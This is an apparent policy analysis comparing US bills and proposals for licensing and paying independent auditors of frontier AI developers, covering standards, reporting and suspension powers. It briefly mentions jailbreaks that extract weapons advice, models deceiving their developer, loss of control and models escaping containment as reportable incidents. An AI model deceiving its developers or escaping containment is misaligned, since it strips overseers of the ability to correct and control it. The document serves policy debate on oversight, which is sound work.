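In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. Under the draft, CAISI would license private verifiers, and the largest developers would have to hire one. In July, the two representatives introduced a revised version of the draft's oversight rules as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis from the Canary Institute, describes the changes.

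Anthropic has been circulating its own bill in Congress. Politico published the bill on 16 October, and Stanciuc (2026) summarises its terms in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

| Choice | Federation of American Scientists | June draft | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves evaluators? | The clearinghouse | CAISI, by licence | The Commerce Department, by licence, for the largest developers' verifiers | Nobody; evaluators register and certify themselves |
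| Who assigns them? | The clearinghouse | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Who pays? | Companies that opt into a fee | The developer | The developer | The developer, if payment doesn't depend on the result |
| What standard applies? | Minimum standards for auditors | Benefits must outweigh catastrophic risk | Adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk | No official standard |
| Who hears the findings? | Not among its four main recommendations | CAISI, and state attorneys general who opt in | Commerce, within 72 hours if the risk is imminent | Commerce, within 72 hours if the risk is imminent |
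| What follows a bad report? | Not among its four main recommendations | The developer must respond | Commerce can suspend a model over an imminent catastrophic risk | Commerce can ask a court to block a model over such a risk |

### Who approves evaluators

The June draft would require an applicant for a licence to show that it was independent of the AI industry. The applicant would also have to submit a plan for testing a developer's safeguards, checking that the developer had fixed any problems and keeping its own methods up to date. CAISI would have to revoke the licence if those methods became obsolete.

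Anthropic's bill has no such requirements. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who expects evaluators to compete by offering "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". The omission is odd because Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* says that governments and industry should set standards for evaluators.

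An official who grants licences to evaluators can also refuse them for political reasons. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has funded much AI safety research. An official who shared that view could exclude some of the people who know the models best. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary would appoint the official in charge without Senate confirmation. The Federation also warns that recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent. Its proposed clearinghouse would leave the audits to private firms, but the government would still oversee them. The June draft provides for expert panels to advise on licences, and publishing their advice would make a political refusal easier to spot.

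Fathom, a non-profit, has promoted licensed verifiers for several years. It backed California's SB 813, a 2025 bill that in an early version had the state's attorney general approve verifiers, and it now supports the FRONTIER Act. In Fathom's model, the government sets the result that developers must achieve, private verifiers compete to find better ways of checking it, and a verifier loses its licence if its checks prove unreliable in practice.

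Revoking a careless tester's licence works well for toasters, because the unsafe ones it approved soon start catching fire. It is a poor safeguard against catastrophes because they are rare. A lax AI verifier might keep its licence for years before anything went wrong, and revoking it then would be too late to prevent the harm.

Jailbreak reports could provide earlier evidence. If a finder easily got weapons advice from a model that a verifier had just passed, the licensing body could ask how the verifier had missed it. The June draft would have helped because it counts "a failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures" as a critical safety incident, and this arguably covers a jailbreak. Developers would have had 15 days to report one to CAISI, and members of the public could have reported it too. The FRONTIER Act shortens the deadline to 72 hours but seems to have dropped this category. According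 to the Canary Institute, the only incidents the Act covers when no harm has occurred are stolen or exposed model weights, deception of the developer and loss of control.

### Who chooses and who pays

Suppose a verifier earns $10 million a year from each of two developers and finds that one developer's biology filter barely works. If it reports this, it may lose half its income when the contract comes up for renewal. Anthropic's bill would ban payments that depend on the result, but it wouldn't stop the developer from hiring a different verifier the next year. Only about five companies would need a licensed verifier under the FRONTIER Act, so a verifier that lost one client might struggle to replace it.

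A developer could also ask several verifiers how they would test its models and then hire the least demanding one. A licence sets a minimum standard, but developers would still have a reason to choose a verifier that only met it.

Bond ratings provide good evidence that payment affects judgement. Until 1974, the rating agency Standard & Poor's charged investors for its ratings, while its rival Moody's already charged the companies that issued the bonds. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares bonds that both agencies rated between 1971 and 1978. Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings than Moody's while investors were paying, but its ratings rose to match Moody's after it began charging issuers. The increase came in bonds where the agency had more to gain from pleasing the issuer, such as those likely to bring in higher fees.

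*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and sent technicians to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accurate readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories cut their pollution.

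This is the best evidence for the Federation's plan, which would also separate auditors from the companies they audit. But the researchers changed several things at once, so assignment alone might have achieved much less. The repeat measurements probably mattered too. Under the June draft, CAISI could similarly order an extra audit to reproduce a verifier's findings.

Evaluating AI differs from auditing factory pollution and rating bonds in ways that weaken the comparison. A second technician can measure the same chimney and get roughly the same number, but two good evaluators can look at the same logs and disagree about whether a model was trying to deceive its developer. Investors can eventually check ratings against thousands of bonds that did or didn't default, but AI catastrophes will hopefully be too rare to allow a similar check. Gujarat also had hundreds of factories to share among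 its auditors. With five AI developers and a handful of qualified evaluators, random assignment would keep selecting the same evaluators. Evaluators also take weeks to learn a company's systems, so a clearinghouse would do better to assign them for two or three years than for a single audit.

Financial auditing offers a compromise in which companies pay their auditors, but a board inspects the audit firms' work. Congress created the board after the collapse of the energy company Enron, whose auditor, Arthur Andersen, had also worked for it as a consultant. Congress also banned auditors from selling many other services to the listed companies they audit. *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime* uses the Enron case to argue for independent AI assessment. The FRONTIER Act takes a smaller step toward such oversight by ordering the Government Accountability Office,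 which works for Congress, to report each year on whether AI auditors remain independent.

The Federation's plan may be hard to pass. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress told the Securities and Exchange Commission to study a system for assigning rating agencies to some kinds of bonds, but the Commission never adopted one. An opt-in fee is easier to win support for, but a developer that expected a harsh auditor could decline to take part.

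Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* proposes a pooled fund run by an independent non-profit, which would reduce the competition-law risk of rivals pooling their money. The fund, like the one proposed for a jailbreak clearing house, would be safer if contributions were compulsory. The June draft already lets CAISI charge large developers for the cost of running the licensing scheme, and Congress could extend that fee to cover the audits.

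### What standard evaluators apply

The test in the June draft is whether a developer has reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it. The draft uses the same threshold for catastrophic risk as California's SB 53 and covers causes such as help with a biological weapon or an autonomous cyberattack. On a simple reading, a model with a 1% chance of causing $500 billion in damage could pass if its expected benefits exceeded $5 billion. Many people would find that unacceptable, especially if they bore the risk while others got the benefits. Safety specialists would also have to estimate a product's economic value, which few of them know how to do.

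According to Fathom's summary, the FRONTIER Act requires "adequate mitigation" of catastrophic risk. This standard avoids the need for an economic forecast but leaves the verifier and the government to decide what is adequate.

There is a reasonable case for leaving the details open. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warns that it is still very hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors intend. If Congress wrote today's tests into law, developers might spend years training models to pass outdated tests. But Anthropic's bill goes too far in leaving the details open. Hashim points out that it would never let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or define a safe model, so only Congress could correct a mistake.

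A rule can set how thorough an audit must be without prescribing the tests. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) is a non-profit whose launch Fortune covered in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). Its paper *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four levels of assurance. At level 1, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time. The higher levels require deeper access and more checking. At level 4, auditors verify the company's claims continuously, with methods that should work even if the company tries to deceive them.

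The levels measure how much a reader can rely on an audit, so a company could get a bad result at level 4 or a good one at level 1. Audits under the White House accord may vary widely in quality. If companies had to publish their levels, a bank comparing two clean audits could see how thorough each one was.

### Who sees the report

Under the June draft, verifiers could ask for unredacted records, staff interviews and access to systems. Developers could impose narrow security rules, but verifiers would have to describe any significant limits in their reports. These access rights are much stronger than those OpenAI has agreed to in its pilots.

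Evaluators who have good access still need good records. Germer (2026) argues in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* that oversight starts too late if companies don't keep records as events happen. For example, a verifier who arrives in December can't find out why staff downgraded a jailbreak in March if nobody wrote down the reason.

Customers would see little of what the verifier found. The verifier's report would go to CAISI, and the draft exempts it from freedom of information requests. CAISI would publish only periodic summaries that combine findings from several audits. For example, a hospital might learn that some developers had weak biology filters, but not whether its own supplier was one of them.

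Anthropic's published policy is better on this point because it calls for developers to hire an evaluator that publishes a review of their risk reports. Congress could require every audit to produce a short public statement of the verdict, the scope, the assurance level and the number of serious problems the developer hasn't fixed, which would be of little help to an attacker.

### What follows a bad report

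The June draft sets strict reporting requirements. Within 30 days of an audit, the developer would have to tell CAISI what it planned to do, and the verifier would give a signed opinion on whether that was enough. If a verifier later decided that a model was no longer safe enough, it would have seven days to tell CAISI, and the developer would have seven more to respond.

Under the draft, a developer could be fined up to $1 million a day for refusing to hire a verifier or give it access, but there is no fine for rejecting the verifier's advice. CAISI could write rules requiring repairs in some cases. Without such rules, a developer could comply even if it admitted that it had fixed nothing.

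*The FRONTIER Act* (2026) would also let the Commerce Department suspend a model for 45 days if the Commerce Secretary found an imminent catastrophic risk, which the House of Representatives' text defines as one that is "present or impending". A final order could then suspend the model for 90 days. The department could bar the developer from using the model internally as well. The developer would get a fast hearing at which the government had to prove its case, and violating an order could cost up to $10 million a day.

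Under Anthropic's bill, Commerce would have to persuade a federal court that a model posed a foreseeable and imminent catastrophic risk before blocking it. The judge would decide "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how a block would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who said the bill made him "viscerally angry", points out that it doesn't tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available. No other agency could suspend a model, and the bill would also limit state courts and legislatures.

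Anthropic understandably wants a judge involved. In June the government took the company's newest models offline with a letter that, by Anthropic's account, gave no details of the problem. A court would have demanded evidence. But someone using a model to attack a power grid may do most of the damage before a judge has read the filings. The FRONTIER Act's approach is better because it lets the government act first but requires it to justify itself soon afterwards.

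An Anthropic spokesperson defended the bill as "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He suggested that later proposals would deal with some other complaints, but didn't promise to add a licence for evaluators or change the court's role. Hashim, a strong critic, still thinks the bill improves on the FRONTIER Act in its rules on company security and on models that escape containment.

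### When an assessment protects the company

CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed scheme could "do more to protect AI companies than people". Such a scheme could also miss the most important causes of risk or the harms that affect the most people. All three bills define risk so narrowly that a chatbot could give thousands of patients bad advice without failing its audit.

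CDT's example is a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18. Many of the others may not have broken the law, because employers largely decide whether it covers their tools. Any scheme that lets developers define the scope of their own audits could have the same problem.

The danger is greater if passing an audit limits a company's liability. The early version of California's SB 813 would have let developers use a certificate from an approved verifier as a defence in injury lawsuits. Supporters argue that such protection gives companies a reason to volunteer for strict checks. But a developer that chose and paid a lenient verifier would also gain protection against lawsuits from people its model injured, who would have had no say in the audit and might never see the report.

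The June draft avoids this by leaving ordinary injury claims against developers alone and protecting the verifiers instead. If a model they had audited caused a catastrophe, victims could sue them only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, and would need clear and convincing evidence. Some protection is reasonable, because a small non-profit couldn't insure itself against billions of dollars in claims. But the threat of a lawsuit is one of the few things that discourages auditors from favouring their clients. A cap on damages would keep some of that deterrent without bankrupting every verifier that made a mistake.

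### Cost, staff and secrets

Cost is a fairly weak objection to auditing the largest developers. A team of 20 specialists at $400,000 each would cost $8 million a year, or 0.02% of revenue at a company with $40 billion in sales. The same team would cost 16% of revenue at a company with $50 million in sales, but the FRONTIER Act would require an audit of that company only if it had also spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years.

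Finding the specialists would be harder. Five such teams would need 100 people, while METR has six at Anthropic and Apollo has six at OpenAI. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration's *Ecosystem Requirements* had already quoted a warning of a "substantial gap" between the demand for responsible-AI experts and their supply, and recommended more investment in training. A strict independence rule would shrink the supply further. Congress could start with one full audit a year instead of the two in the June draft.

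Verifiers would also hold secrets from several competitors, which would make them attractive to thieves. Under the Federation's plan, a developer couldn't choose the firm it trusted most to protect its secrets. The developer should be able to object to an assigned auditor for a specific reason, such as poor security or work for a rival, as long as someone else decides whether the objection is fair.

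### Seats for customers and affected people

None of these proposals clearly gives customers or affected people a vote. The June draft would require CAISI to consult academics, open-source developers, businesses and public bodies when it writes the rules. A bank could comment as a business, but patients and the targets of cyberattacks aren't on the list. The Federation's four main recommendations cover oversight, accreditation, funding and assignment, but not representation.

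The pooled fund proposed in Tech Policy Press comes closest to giving groups outside industry a say in what evaluators test, because its managers would take advice from civil society groups as well as industry. These groups would only advise, but the managers could decide which risks to pay evaluators to examine. If hospitals and patient groups were among the advisers, they could ask for tests of the medical advice that models give, which the bills in Congress leave out.

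### After the November elections

The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Like the flaw-reporting bill, it will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it by early January. Democrats won both houses in November, and Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, though it would still need President Trump's signature. The bill has sponsors from both parties, which should improve its chances.

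The June draft now matters mainly for provisions that the FRONTIER Act left out, such as whistleblower protection. Anthropic's bill is still a draft, which the company has promised to revise, and the Federation's clearinghouse is still a policy proposal. Companies could immediately use AVERI's levels to tell readers how thorough an audit was, since this doesn't require a law.

State schemes have the least certain future, because both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's bill would override state rules on outside audits of frontier developers, including the Illinois audits due to start in 2028. If Congress passed either bill and a court later struck down its federal duties, the ban on state rules might stay in force. The Canary Institute thinks one extra sentence in the FRONTIER Act would prevent this by making the ban depend on those duties.
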